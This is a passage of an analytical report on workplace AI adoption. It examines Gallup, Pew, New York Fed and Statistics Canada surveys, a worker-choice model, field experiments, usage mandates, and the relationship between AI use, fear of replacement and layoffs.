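A business account is safer if its contract limits how the provider can use and keep the data. *Morgan v. V2X Decision Marks Signals a Turning Point for AI Data* (Smith, 2026) describes a ruling that lets the parties in one case put confidential material into an AI tool only if a contract bars the provider from training on it. The court also required a right to have the data deleted. A law firm could reasonably apply the same two conditions when choosing a tool for client work, but it would still need to check who can see the chats and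 which files the tool can open.

Other employees have reason to be more careful with legal questions, even in an approved tool. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that the Heppner ruling's reasoning extends to some business services that let nonlawyers ask legal questions. If a personnel manager asks the company chatbot whether a planned dismissal is legal, the dismissed employee may be able to use that chat as evidence against the company.

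A nurse's duty to protect a patient's notes comes from HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. A hospital generally needs a contract called a business associate agreement before an outside company handles identifiable patient information on its behalf. OpenAI offers one for ChatGPT for Healthcare and for healthcare customers who build on its models. A nurse may be able to enter the notes into these products if the hospital has signed the agreement and its own rules allow it. Pasting them into a personal account would usually break the law.

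Often neither of them needs to enter the details. The tone of a letter doesn't depend on the client's real name or the sum in dispute, so the lawyer can use placeholders in the draft and fill them in afterwards. This works less well for a long medical history or an unusual lawsuit, because the facts alone may identify the person.

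## Would training, clear rules or a supportive manager change their minds?

About two in ten non-users whose employers have AI told Gallup that they do not feel prepared to use it effectively. Training could help them, but most non-users did not give that reason. Employees who report clear rules and a supportive manager are much more likely to use AI frequently, though Gallup's surveys cannot show how much of the difference those conditions cause. Most of the experiments published so far tested access to AI or ways of using it, not whether training or support persuades people to start.

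Some people who need training would not say that they feel unprepared. They may type a vague request, get a useless reply and conclude that AI is unhelpful. About a quarter of non-users said they had tried AI and found it unhelpful. Between 25% and 45% said either this or that they felt unprepared, depending on how many gave both answers. That range probably overstates how many people training might win over, because some of the trials failed for reasons no course would fix, and many people who feel unprepared also have other reasons for not using AI.

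Many workers also don't want training. *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace and the Value of Access* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, reports on a representative US survey from November 2025 in which 38% of employed people said training in AI tools was important to them. Of the roughly 60% who disagreed, almost half said they did not expect to use AI in their jobs, and about a fifth did not think it would change their industry.

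The survey also asked workers without employer training how much of their salary they would give up for an otherwise identical job with extensive AI training. About 61% said they would give up nothing. The average was 11.4% of salary, because a minority named large amounts. The question was hypothetical, though, and probably few people would actually give up a tenth of their pay for training.

Workers without a college degree were willing to give up significantly more than graduates were. Only 23% of workers without a degree had used AI at work in the past year, compared with 59% of graduates, so some of the people least likely to use AI do want help with it.

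Few workers get that help. In the same survey, 15.9% said their employer offered any AI training. Ipsos' *The Path to AI Fluency* (2026), a survey for Google, found that 14% had been offered training and 37% had been given guidance on using AI. Many companies also struggle because staff have little free time to experiment, according to Semafor's *Behind Microsoft’s efforts to push AI adoption*, which describes a three-week AI boot camp for Microsoft's own employees.

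### How AI use varies with support

Among employees in organizations that have adopted AI, Kemp compares those who strongly agree with four statements about their workplace to those who do not. The table gives the share of frequent users in each group.

| Statement | Strongly agree | Do not strongly agree | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI integrates well with the systems and processes I use | 88% | 55% | 33 |
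| My manager actively supports using AI | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| My organization supports experimenting with AI | 72% | 44% | 28 |
| My organization has clear AI policies | 68% | 47% | 21 |

The second column includes people who agree, but not strongly, so it does not describe workers without any support. The differences also overlap, since a manager who encourages AI probably works for a company that allows experiments. They can't be added together, because the total would be 116 points and the maximum possible difference is 100.

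In these organizations, every role except leaders, who are a small minority, has a rate of frequent AI use below the 55% in the first row. The overall rate is therefore almost certainly below 55%, which would be impossible if everyone had answered the question. Many answers are probably missing, perhaps because Gallup asked only AI users or because non-users had no opinion. So the 33-point gap is weak evidence about what would persuade non-users.

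The other three rows have a different limitation because they measure frequent use. A manager who gets monthly users to use AI every week widens the gap without persuading any non-users to start. Kemp does not report how many non-users have a supportive manager, which would be more useful here.

Clear policies are associated with the smallest difference. Rules would most directly help people who worry about privacy and security, by telling them which tools they may use and what they may enter. But those worries probably limit existing use more than they keep people from starting. A clear policy can also be restrictive. In the New York Fed survey, 11% of workers said their employer prohibits AI tools.

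### What Makridis found in Gallup's panel

Makridis's April 2026 paper draws on Gallup surveys of 33,743 employees aged 20 to 65, conducted between 2023 and early 2026. More than 60% of them answered in at least two rounds. Gallup asked them whether their organization had communicated a clear plan or strategy for integrating AI into its current practices. About 26% now say it has, up from 15% in 2024.

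Makridis used a regression to compare people of similar age, sex, race, education, family situation and working hours in the same survey round. Those who reported a clear strategy were more likely to be frequent users, by 29 percentage points. The gap was still 27 points (about 24 to 29, allowing for sampling error) after he accounted for six other features of the workplace, including recent feedback, respect and trust in leadership.

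Most of the six features no longer predicted frequent use once the regression included strategy. Trust in leadership still did, but its effect was small. An increase of one standard deviation in trust was associated with a 1.6-point increase in frequent use.

The comparison covers all employees, including those whose employers have not adopted AI. Few of those workers will report a clear AI strategy, so part of the 27-point difference probably reflects access to AI. The main regression also leaves out occupation and industry, because that information is missing for many respondents. A software company is more likely than a restaurant to have an AI strategy, and its employees would use AI more even without one.

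Makridis follows the same people over time, including some who changed employers, but those comparisons cover engagement, burnout and job satisfaction. The 27-point gap in frequent AI use is between different people. Frequent use has grown since 2024 mainly because occasional users began using AI more.

### Why support might move some people and not others

In its full form, Makridis's model of a worker weighing the benefit of AI per task (*B*) against the cost of experimenting and adjusting (*c*) includes three things an employer can influence. The worker chooses the fraction of tasks to do with AI, *a*, that maximizes

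*a* · *B*(*E*, *S*) − *c*(*a*; *θ*)

The three are:

- *E* is how much the employer has invested in making AI fit the work, through training, redesigned workflows and connections to existing software.
- *S* is how clearly managers communicate about AI, including what employees may use it for.
- *θ* is trust, or how safe employees feel making early mistakes. More trust lowers the cost of each further step.

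The benefit rises with *E*, and rises more when *S* is high. For example, a training course helps employees more when they know which of their tasks they may use AI for.

In Makridis's worked example, using AI for a share *a* of tasks has a cost of *a*²/(2*θ*), where *θ* is the worker's trust. The worker increases use until the marginal cost, *a*/*θ*, equals the marginal benefit, *B*. The best choice is therefore *a*\* = *θB*, capped at 1. If *B* is 0.3 and *θ* is 1, the worker uses AI for 30% of tasks, and doubling trust raises that to 60%.

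This example has no room for a non-user who would gain anything from AI, because the first small step costs almost nothing. To represent people with objections, suppose that each task done with AI also carries a fixed cost *κ* that trust does not reduce. For someone who thinks AI companies stole their training data, *κ* is the discomfort of using the product anyway. This *κ* term is this reference's addition, and Makridis uses the same letter for something else. The cost becomes *κa* + *a*²/(2*θ*), and the best choice becomes

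*a*\* = max(0, *θ*(*B* − *κ*)), up to a ceiling of 1.

More trust (*θ*) now raises use (*a*\*) only if the benefit *B* is greater than the objection *κ*. Otherwise, use stays at zero however high trust is. The table shows the results for three invented workers.

| Worker | *B* | *κ* | Use at *θ* = 0.5 | Use at *θ* = 1 | Use at *θ* = 1 if *B* rises by 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hesitant | 0.6 | 0.1 | 25% | 50% | 80% |
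| Objects to AI | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Has little use for AI | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 25% |

Doubling trust doubles the hesitant worker's use of AI but doesn't change the other two workers' use. Better tools or training raise *B* and can lead all three to use AI, though the objector only barely. For someone who objects to AI regardless of its consequences, *κ* is so large that no realistic benefit exceeds it. An employer might still lower *κ* by addressing the objection itself, for example by switching to a tool whose maker paid for its training data.

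In Gallup's survey, 43% of non-users are ethically opposed and 39% do not believe AI can help, so between 18% and 57% gave neither reason. That is roughly the range of non-users who could resemble the hesitant worker. A supportive manager has the best chance with this group. Some of them have already tried AI and found it unhelpful, so they may need better tools as well as encouragement.

### Does support cause people to use AI?

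A manager may support AI because it already works for the team. For example, the head of a software team might see it save hours every week and tell everyone to use it, while a warehouse supervisor might have no reason to bring it up. Answers from the two teams would fit the pattern Gallup found even if neither manager had influenced anyone.

Users may also be more likely to notice that a strategy exists. Someone who uses AI every day will read the company's message about it, which a non-user may delete. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, half of them frequent users, and announces a strategy to everyone that doesn't change how much anyone uses AI. If 60% of the frequent users and 30% of the others remember it, 450 people will report a clear strategy, and 300 of them (67%) will be frequent users. Of the 550 who report none, 200 (36%) will be frequent users. The gap is 30 points, slightly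 more than Makridis found.

Makridis finds signs that reports of a strategy depend partly on who is answering. College graduates are about 10 points more likely than other workers to report one, and full-time workers are 5 to 9 points more likely than part-time workers. These gaps exist partly because the groups work for different employers, but Makridis concludes that they also reflect differences in how much people hear within the same organization.

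Employees' general attitudes to work could also produce some of the pattern. Gallup's *Employee Engagement Remains Flat as AI Adoption Accelerates* reports that 48% of employees whose manager actively supports AI are engaged in their work, compared with 30% of other employees. Engaged people may think better of their managers and also be more willing to try new tools. Some respondents also tend to choose "strongly agree" whatever the question, which could help explain why employees with manager support were 9.3 times as likely as others to strongly agree that AI has transformed how their organization works.

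Changes over time are so far only weak evidence of whether manager support increases AI use. According to Gallup, manager support for AI rose by four points between the first and second quarters of 2026. Even if support caused the whole 34-point difference in Kemp's comparison, that rise would add only about 1.4 points to frequent use (0.04 × 34). Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) reports that frequent use among all workers rose by two points over the same period, to 30%. More employers also adopted AI in those months and the tools improved, so frequent use could have risen without any change in manager support.

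Makridis discusses selection and reverse causality and does not claim to have identified causes. Support very likely has some effect, since some employees surely wait for permission or for someone to show them how. But an employer that added a strategy or trained its managers would probably gain much less than 27 or 34 points, and the gain among non-users could be smaller still.

### What experiments have tested

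The best evidence would come from offering training or support to randomly chosen employees and comparing their use of AI with their colleagues' use, but the published experiments mostly tested other things.

In one large experiment, companies gave Microsoft Copilot licenses to randomly chosen employees but did not require them to use it for particular tasks. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports that 10% of those who received a license never used it. A companion paper, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), found that on average only 38% of license holders used it in a given week, so access alone did not make most of them regular users.

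The companies were very large, and Microsoft's marketing team recruited them, so their staff may have been unusually open to AI. But most companies kept their highest-priority employees out of the experiment, because participants had only a 50% chance of getting a license. Some companies also ran introductory training sessions, which may have raised early use, but they did not assign the training at random, so its effect is hard to separate from curiosity about a new tool.

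Use was also partial in customer service, a job that suits AI well. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, which gave some of its service agents an assistant that suggested replies. Usage averaged about 29% measured by agent and day and 22% measured by chat, and it varied widely between agents. During the experiment, agents increasingly accepted the assistant's suggestions in full.

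Experience with AI may also change people's opinion of it. *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026) surveyed employees with Copilot licenses twice. Scientific staff were at first more reserved about the tool than administrative staff, but became considerably more positive, especially about productivity and workload. Perceived usefulness explained acceptance better than technical reliability did. However, the study had no comparison group, and license holders are likely to be more willing to use AI than people who refuse a license.

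*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) randomly assigned 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap to one of two kinds of AI training. One group learned to treat AI as a "thought partner", while the other had standard lessons on Copilot's features. Both groups had training and access, and the study measured the quality of their documents, their experience and their beliefs, so it can show which kind of training works better for people already using the tool, but not whether training gets anyone to start.

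Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish experiment suggests that information alone may not be enough either. A course that lets people practice on their own tasks could do better, because it also reduces the effort of learning.

### What happens when employers require AI use

Requiring employees to use AI gets them to try it. *When Less Is More* (2026) studies employees of a company that had given them access to an AI assistant. By the end of March 2025, only 14.8% had ever sent it a query. On March 31, the company began requiring 200 queries, and first-time use rose sharply. The data cover office and other non-production staff outside headquarters and the AI department.

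This before-and-after comparison has no control group, but the timing makes it very likely that the requirement caused most of the increase. The increase is also evidence that many non-users will use AI if directly told to. Some of them may never have had a reason to open the tool.

The measure of first use counts everyone who has ever sent a query, so it can only go up, even if most people stop using AI the next day. *When Less Is More* treats first use as initial experimentation and asks whether employees built AI into their work or sent queries to satisfy the metric. At 15 seconds a query, an employee could send 200 in 50 minutes without doing any useful work.

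The objector in the invented example shows why token compliance is likely. With *θ* at 1, using AI for a tenth of all tasks brings this worker a benefit of 0.06, but discomfort takes away 0.08 and adjustment another 0.005, leaving a net loss of 0.025. The worker will comply if the penalty for refusing is greater than that loss. But every task beyond the target adds to the loss, so the objector does exactly the required amount and stops when the requirement ends. The hesitant worker might keep using AI after finding out that it is useful.

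A company that sets a target for AI use could distinguish workers who have adopted AI from those who use it only to meet the target by checking whether usage clusters just above the target and whether it continues after the company lifts the requirement. If the company looks only at the total number of queries, both groups may look successful.

Tracking use can also make employees more cautious. In *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs toward the tasks*, Cawley (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that leaders who push AI can make workers feel watched. In Makridis's model, feeling watched would lower *θ*, because people who think a manager is reading the log will be less willing to make a clumsy first attempt. Employees who already worry about privacy would have another reason to worry. A company can reduce this problem by counting only whether people use the tool and telling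 them that nobody will read what they type.

BBVA, a large Spanish bank, relied on volunteers instead. Alfaro, Cabrales and colleagues (2026), several of whom have a stake in the program's success, describe in *Harvard Business Review* how the bank gave employees a secure version of ChatGPT and built a network of "Champions" and "Wizards" to teach their colleagues, without central mandates. BBVA says that all its employees now have access to generative AI and more than half use it every week, which still leaves a large minority who do not. The bank had no comparison group.

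A trial at one of Europe's largest banks, apparently BBVA, focuses on that minority. *Moving Laggards* (Alfaro et al., 2026) describes a plan to divide about 10,000 employees at random into four equal groups. From May 18 to June 14, 2026, the groups were due to receive short training sessions, emails encouraging AI use, both or neither. The main outcome is the number of messages each employee sends to OpenAI's tools. The researchers also planned to check whether employees were still using the tools five to eight weeks later. Results do not appear to be out yet.

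With about 5,000 people offered training and 5,000 not, the trial would measure the difference in the share who use AI at all to within about 2 percentage points, so it could detect an effect much smaller than the gaps in Gallup's surveys. Three of the researchers work for OpenAI, which sells the tools, and three for BBVA, but they registered the outcomes in advance, which makes it harder to report only the favorable ones.

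Two other trials at banks are at an earlier stage. *A Randomized Evaluation of the Impact of GenAI Training* (2026), registered in August, will test training for staff whose work depends on relationships with clients. *Generative AI and Technology Adoption in Organizations* comes closest to testing personal support. Every bank branch in the trial will get an AI tool and training, and some will also get a designated colleague who helps others use the tool. The researchers choose helpers who are both helpful and good with technology, and will measure whether branches with a helper adopt the tool more. The trial runs until the end of 2027 and will not test manager support directly, because the helper is not a manager.

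## Do workers avoid AI because they fear being replaced?

Probably few workers avoid AI because they fear being replaced. The Semafor article on the February survey listed this fear among non-users' reasons, but O'Brien and Sanders describe it as less of a reason than the others. Non-users with AI available are only about 8% to 14% of the workforce, so if fewer than 20% of them chose this reason, those who did make up less than 3% of all US workers. Gallup's other data also show more fear of replacement among frequent AI users than among occasional users.

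The survey may miss some non-users who fear being replaced. Telling a pollster that you like your current methods is easier than admitting that you are afraid, so a worker with both motives might give only the first.

Workers who fear for their jobs may still use AI. Scott Segal, a Virginia social worker, is the only person in the Associated Press story who expects AI to replace him, and he uses it regularly. His backup plan is a business that would escort patients between medical appointments, and he asks chatbots how to save for retirement. Elizabeth Bloch and Thuy Pisone don't use AI for some tasks, but they say nothing in the story about losing their own jobs.

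### How many workers fear for their jobs?

In February, 18% of US employees told Gallup that technology was very or somewhat likely to eliminate their job within five years, up from 15% in 2025. The share was 23% in organizations that have adopted AI. Those organizations employ about 41% of workers, so the share among everyone else must have been about 14% or 15% ((18 − 0.41 × 23) ÷ 0.59 = 14.5).

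Most of these people chose "somewhat likely". Makridis reports in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* that in most rounds of the survey, only 3% to 4% of workers say they are very likely to lose their job.

AI may not be the only reason for the higher figure in AI-adopting organizations. Staff cuts give the remaining employees reason to worry, whether or not AI caused them. Kemp reports that 23% of employees in AI-adopting organizations say their employer is cutting staff, compared with 16% in organizations without AI. They are also more likely to say it is hiring (34% against 28%). But among employers with at least 10,000 staff, employees of AI adopters report cuts slightly more often than growth (33% against 30%), while employees of non-adopters report growth much more often than cuts (36% against 23%).

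In September, Saad (2026) reported in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, a Gallup article, that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. Gallup asked different questions in the two surveys, so the results don't show that fear rose from 18% in February to 27% in August. In an earlier round of the August survey, Gallup (2023) asked workers whether they were "worried or not worried" about this happening to them "in the near future". A person who sees a one-in-ten chance of losing their job can be worried about it and still call it unlikely.

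The September figure also comes from a much smaller survey. Gallup (2026) interviewed 507 employed adults by telephone, with a margin of error of up to 6 points. If the 2025 poll was about as precise, the margin for the change between the two years is about 7 points, so the one-year rise is about as large as sampling error alone could produce. The rise since 2017 is clearer, since only 13% were worried then, though the question was worded slightly differently.

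Most of the recent increase seems to have been among graduates. The share of graduates who were worried rose from 20% in 2023 to 29% in August 2026, while the share of other workers went from about 24% to 25%. The 2023 figures are from Gallup's tables, and the 2026 figures are from Astro Awani's *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026), a Malaysian news report on the poll. Each group has only a few hundred people, so this is weak evidence. But it fits with the other surveys below, because graduates are much more likely to use AI at work.

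Far more people expect AI to take jobs in general than expect it to take their own. In 2026, 79% of Americans told Gallup that AI would reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. In a Fox News poll in March, about six in ten registered voters expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates within five years, but about seven in ten employed voters had little or no concern about their own jobs. Many workers who object to AI because they worry about other people's jobs may feel safe in their own.

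### Frequent users are more afraid

Makridis found that fear of being replaced was more common among Gallup panel members who used AI frequently than among those who used it infrequently. This is the opposite of what we would expect if fear kept many people away from AI. In most rounds between 2023 and early 2026, frequent users were more than twice as likely as infrequent users to say that they would very likely lose their job to technology within five years. The gap was widest in 2024, at 6.7 percentage points, but the great majority of frequent users did not give this answer.

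The size of the difference depends on what the analysis controls for. In Makridis (2026), *The Sum of All (Workplace) Fears*, the working paper on the same data, frequent use is associated with an increase in perceived risk of 3 to 12.9 points. The increase is 6 points in the model with the fullest set of controls that also includes respect at work.

Makridis mainly compares people who use AI a lot with people who use it a little. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on people who don't use AI at work at all. The researchers surveyed about 25,100 US workers between December 2024 and March 2026 and asked them to estimate their chance, from 0% to 100%, of losing their job to generative AI within two years. The average estimate was 25% among workers who used AI in their job and 18%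 among those who didn't. More than half of the non-users (53%) put the chance below 5%, compared with 40% of users.

The reported levels of risk are hard to believe. Hartley and colleagues cite a New York Fed survey in which workers put their chance of losing their job for any reason at 13% a year, or about 24% over two years (1 − 0.87²). An average risk of 20% from AI alone would leave very little risk from all other causes. People often answer such questions loosely, for example by saying 50% when they have no idea. The difference between users and non-users is probably more reliable, although the survey did not ask non-users this question until its last round.

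### Why would use and fear go together?

AI is most useful in the jobs it could most easily take over, so a programmer has more reason than a roofer both to use AI and to worry about it. Makridis finds more fear in occupations where generative AI can do more of the tasks, and the gap between these and other occupations began to widen in early 2026. Hartley and colleagues report the same pattern, with an average perceived risk of 21% in the more exposed occupations and 16% in the less exposed ones.

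But the type of job doesn't seem to explain everything. Hartley and colleagues also compared AI users of similar age and background within the same occupational group. Each additional ten hours of weekly AI use was associated with a 3.2-point increase in the perceived chance of losing their job to AI. The groups are very broad, though. "Computer and mathematical occupations" includes both people who write routine code and people who decide what to build.

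A second explanation is that people learn what AI can do by using it. In the same survey, the more fearful users were more likely to use AI for programming, mathematics and designing technology. Nearly half of the less fearful users used it for writing, compared with about a third of the more fearful. A programmer who watches AI write a working program in a few minutes sees it do the work they are paid for, while someone who uses it to tidy up emails sees a convenience.

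Ford (2026), in *Substance or Spectacle?*, tested a version of this idea on a Pew survey from December 2022. In that survey, 71% of employed adults expected AI to have a major impact on workers in general over 20 years, but only 40% expected one on themselves. Ford reasoned that experience with AI could affect the link between the two beliefs in one of three ways:

- If using AI makes the threat more concrete, heavy users should be more likely to apply their general expectation to themselves.
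- If heavy users take comfort from the tool's mistakes, they should be less likely to do so.
- If people are simply optimistic about themselves whatever they learn, use should make no difference.

The first prediction was right. People who expected a major impact on workers in general were more likely than others to expect one on themselves, by 39 points among lighter users and 51 points among heavy users. Heavy users who did not expect a major impact on workers in general were no more likely than similar lighter users to expect one on themselves.

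Ford's data, however, are poor evidence about today's chatbots. About 35% of the sample counted as heavy users only two weeks after ChatGPT's release, so most of them must have meant other kinds of AI. A "major impact" could also be a good one, such as getting rid of dull paperwork.

Fear can also lead people to use AI. An accountant who thinks AI will take over bookkeeping may learn to use AI, hoping to keep their job. This would produce the same correlation, and neither Ford's survey nor Hartley and colleagues' can rule it out.

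### What following the same people adds

Makridis also compares each worker with their own earlier answers, which removes the effect of anything that stays the same about a person, such as an anxious temperament. The estimates adjust for trends in each industry and occupation.

In these comparisons, the link between frequent AI use and fear of being replaced was weaker among workers who felt their employer treated them well. It was 6.8 points weaker among workers who gave the highest rating for respect at work than among those who gave a lower one. Among workers who felt their organization cared about their wellbeing, it was 11.1 points weaker, though the working paper's abstract gives a maximum of 9.0 points. Good management made little difference to the fears of infrequent users.

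Workers also had lower morale when they feared being replaced. The same workers scored 0.20 standard deviations lower on engagement and 0.18 higher on burnout when they thought they were at least somewhat likely to lose their job to technology than when they had no such concern. They were also 4.1 percentage points more likely to be looking for another job.

Makridis concludes that AI use raises anxiety about displacement unless managers handle it well. That may be right, but tracking the same workers over time doesn't remove the effects of events that change their AI use and their fears at the same time. For example, if a company announces a restructuring and tells everyone to start using AI, its employees will use AI more, fear for their jobs more and feel less respected in the same few months, even if using AI doesn't itself make them afraid.

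These results suggest that reassurance about jobs would mainly help people who already use AI a lot. If non-users resemble infrequent users, reassurance would do little to reduce their fear, and most of them aren't very afraid.

### Could fear still keep some people away?

A minority of workers who avoid AI out of fear may not show up in a correlation across the whole workforce. Roofers and home-care aides have little use for AI and little reason to fear it, so they lower the average level of fear among non-users. Some accountants could still avoid AI because they fear it will replace them. The result on hours of use would not include them, because it covers only people who already use AI.

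An experiment with managers gives some reason to think that some workers avoid AI because they fear being replaced. For *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,000 managers in the United States and United Kingdom and randomly assigned each to watch a video about AI's productivity benefits, its potential to displace workers, or an unrelated topic. The video about displacement reduced managers' intentions to adopt AI and promote it by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. If intentions follow a bell curve, this would move a manager from the middle of the group to about the 31st to 34th percentile.

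This is better causal evidence than the surveys provide, because the managers were randomly assigned to videos. But it does not show that they feared for their own jobs. They may have been thinking of their employees, which would make their reluctance closer to an ethical objection. The experiment also measured their intentions just after a video, and such effects often fade.

### Does avoiding AI protect a job?

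One worker's refusal to use AI probably does little to stop an employer from automating the job, because the employer can learn what AI can do from vendors, competitors or other employees. Refusing makes more sense if using the tool would help the company learn how to replace the worker, a worry that Hartley and colleagues mention. But they also note that companies increasingly consider AI use in performance reviews, so refusing is also risky.

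Gallup compared AI use among employed people and people who were unemployed because of a layoff in early 2026. The first and last rows below come from James and Pendell's *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*, and the middle row is the remainder.

| AI use at work | Laid-off workers | Employed workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-users | 62% | 50% |
| Infrequent users | 16% | 22% |
| Frequent users | 22% | 28% |

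The odds that a worker was a non-user are 0.62 ÷ 0.38, or 1.63, for laid-off workers and 0.50 ÷ 0.50, or 1, for employed workers, so the odds ratio is about 1.6. Since only a small share of the workforce is in the laid-off group at any time, non-users were about 1.6 times as likely as users to be in it.

The difference was larger in technology, where workers who used AI less than monthly were three times as likely to be in the laid-off group as those who used it at least monthly. But many laid-off tech workers did use AI. If a quarter of all tech workers used it less than monthly, about half of those who lost their jobs would have used it at least monthly (0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 3 × 0.25)).

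James and Pendell report that the overall pattern holds after accounting for age, education, industry and time since the layoff. They conclude that non-users "appear to have been more vulnerable in the job market", but acknowledge that skills, type of role or something else unmeasured could explain the difference in AI use. The pattern therefore does not show that avoiding AI gets people laid off.

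Gallup counted only laid-off people who were still unemployed, so its comparison leaves out those who had found new work. Suppose employers laid off AI users and non-users at the same rate, but users took three months to find another job and non-users took five. At any moment, about 62% of the people still looking would be non-users (5 ÷ 8), almost exactly the share Gallup found. Users might find work faster because AI skills help them get hired, or because they have other qualifications that do.

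This matters more when hiring is slow. *Concern about finding a job is spiking* (Brown and Rothschild, 2026) reports that by October 2026, new claims for unemployment benefits had been below 200,000 for a month, which has rarely happened since the 1960s. Yet in September, Americans put their chance of finding a new job within three months of a layoff at only 46%. In such a market, the people still unemployed may differ a lot from the people who lost their jobs.

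**AI use was rising.** The laid-off workers had less time to take up AI at work than people still employed in early 2026. About a fifth had lost their jobs more than a year before, and most of the rest within the past year. At the end of 2025, 54% of employees were non-users. Using that figure instead of 50% reduces the odds ratio from 1.6 to about 1.4 (1.63 ÷ (0.54 ÷ 0.46)). Adjusting for time since the layoff can't fully correct for this, because employed people have no layoff date.

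**Users and non-users hold different jobs.** Gallup's Jeffrey Jones found that AI users more often hold good jobs, which may also be more secure. Accounting for industry does not fully remove this difference, since a software company employs both receptionists and engineers. Planned layoffs could also cause non-use, because an employer may not buy AI tools for a team it plans to close.

**More frequent AI use did not go with fewer layoffs.** Infrequent users made up 16% of laid-off workers and 22% of the employed (a ratio of 0.73), while frequent users made up 22% and 28% (0.79). If skill with AI protected people from layoffs, frequent users should have the lower ratio. Using a chatbot a few times a year is unlikely to save anyone's job and is more likely a sign of having a desk job where people occasionally use one. The laid-off group may be small, however, so sampling error could hide a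 real difference between frequent and infrequent users.

The industry figures also make it less clear that using AI protects workers from layoffs. Technology has the highest AI use of any industry, but its workers made up 13% of the laid-off group and 6% of the employed group. The odds ratio for being laid off is about 2.3 for technology workers, larger than the one for workers who don't use AI.

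When Gallup asked laid-off workers to give the main reason for their layoff in their own words, only 1% named AI or automation. Many gave reasons such as restructuring or cost-cutting, which AI may have influenced without their knowing. But Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of generative AI on job openings or job losses in the occupations most exposed to it, so AI had probably not caused a large share of layoffs by early 2026. The 1% figure does not show whether employers dismissed people for refusing to use AI.

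Gallup could use its own panel to better test whether workers who don't use AI are more likely to be laid off. It already knows how often thousands of employed people used AI in February 2026, and a year later it could check which of them had lost their jobs, including those who had since found new ones. It could then compare layoff rates for users and non-users in the same occupation at similar employers, though a difference would not prove that avoiding AI caused the layoffs.

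## Do other surveys agree, and do the reasons match what workers do?

Other surveys support Gallup's finding that many people who do not use AI are content without it. Privacy worries also appear, but are common mainly in surveys that allowed several reasons. These surveys provide almost no check on Gallup's finding that 43% of non-users said they were ethically opposed, because most researchers did not offer ethics as a separate answer.

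### Pew's survey of people who never use chatbots

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults from February 17 to 23, 2026, as Gallup was finishing its own survey. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 51% said they never use AI chatbots. Pew asked these roughly 2,600 people whether each of five possible reasons was a major reason, a minor reason or not a reason.

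| Reason for never using chatbots | Major reason | Major or minor reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not interested in using them | 60% | 83% |
| Concerned about how their personal information will be used | 54% | 79% |
| Don't trust them to give accurate information | 45% | 76% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 55% |
| Think others will judge them for it | 3% | 14% |

Lack of interest is the top reason in Pew's survey, much as preference for current ways of working was in Gallup's. But Gallup's non-users all work for employers that have AI, while Pew's include retirees. 77% of adults aged 65 and older never use chatbots. That age group is a little under a quarter of US adults, so it makes up about a third of Pew's non-users.

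Pew also asked about chatbots in general, while Gallup asked about AI at work. A bookkeeper who plans holidays with ChatGPT but never uses AI at the office counts as a user in Pew's survey but not in Gallup's. For the same reason, the 54% and the 43% measure different privacy worries. Pew's respondents were thinking of their own personal information, while Gallup's answer also covers customers' data and company rules.

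The answer scale also affects the results. On average, non-users in Pew's survey rated 3.1 of the five reasons as at least minor and 1.9 as major. Having to consider each reason in turn probably raised those numbers. *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys* (Smyth, Dillman and colleagues, 2006) found that people select more items when they must answer yes or no to each than when they tick all that apply. If Gallup used a tick list, its percentages would be lower than Pew's even if the two groups felt the same.

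None of Pew's five reasons is an ethical objection. Someone who thinks AI companies stole their training data could only say they were not interested, or choose a reason that fit worse. Some of the 60% may therefore object to AI on ethical grounds, so Pew's results neither confirm nor contradict Gallup's 43%.

None of Gallup's published answers mentions accuracy, which 45% of Pew's non-users called a major reason for not using AI. A worker who distrusts what AI produces probably told Gallup that it could not help or had not been helpful. Elizabeth Bloch's complaint about invented court cases concerns accuracy, so it fits Pew's list better than Gallup's.

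### Canadian workers mostly say AI does not apply to their job

A Canadian survey is closer to Gallup's because it covers AI at work. Statistics Canada added questions about AI to its Labour Force Survey in March 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *How AI is changing the workplace* that 35.9% of workers aged 15 to 69 had used generative AI in their job or business in the previous 12 months.

Among the other 64.1%, more than half (56.0%) said the tools did not apply to their job. Another 21.6% had no interest in them, and 9.8% cited security, privacy, environmental or ethical concerns, according to HR Reporter's *How many Canadian workers are using GenAI?* (2026).

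That 9.8% combines several concerns, yet it is less than a quarter of what Gallup found for ethics alone. This is partly because Statistics Canada included the self-employed and people whose employers have no AI. *Putting AI to work* (Roach, 2026) reports that use ranges from 75.1% among managers to 14.7% among tradespeople and transport and equipment operators. Workers who have no use for AI can avoid it without having an ethical objection.

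Canadian workers also seem to have given fewer reasons each. The three shares add up to 87%, while Gallup's four main reasons add up to 171%. If each Canadian gave only one reason, the 9.8% would be about 22% of the non-users who did not call AI inapplicable (9.8 ÷ 44). That is still half of Gallup's figure for ethics, but workers are less likely to name a concern as their only reason for not using AI than as one of several.

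A worker who says AI does not apply to their job may not know what it could do. Liang reports that 93.4% of Canadian workers had heard of generative AI, but only 51.5% were familiar with how it could apply to their current work. If nearly all of the 35.9% who used it were familiar with this, only about 24% of non-users were ((51.5 − 35.9) ÷ 64.1). Since 56% of non-users said AI did not apply to their work, at least 32% would have said so without being familiar with how it could (56 − 24).

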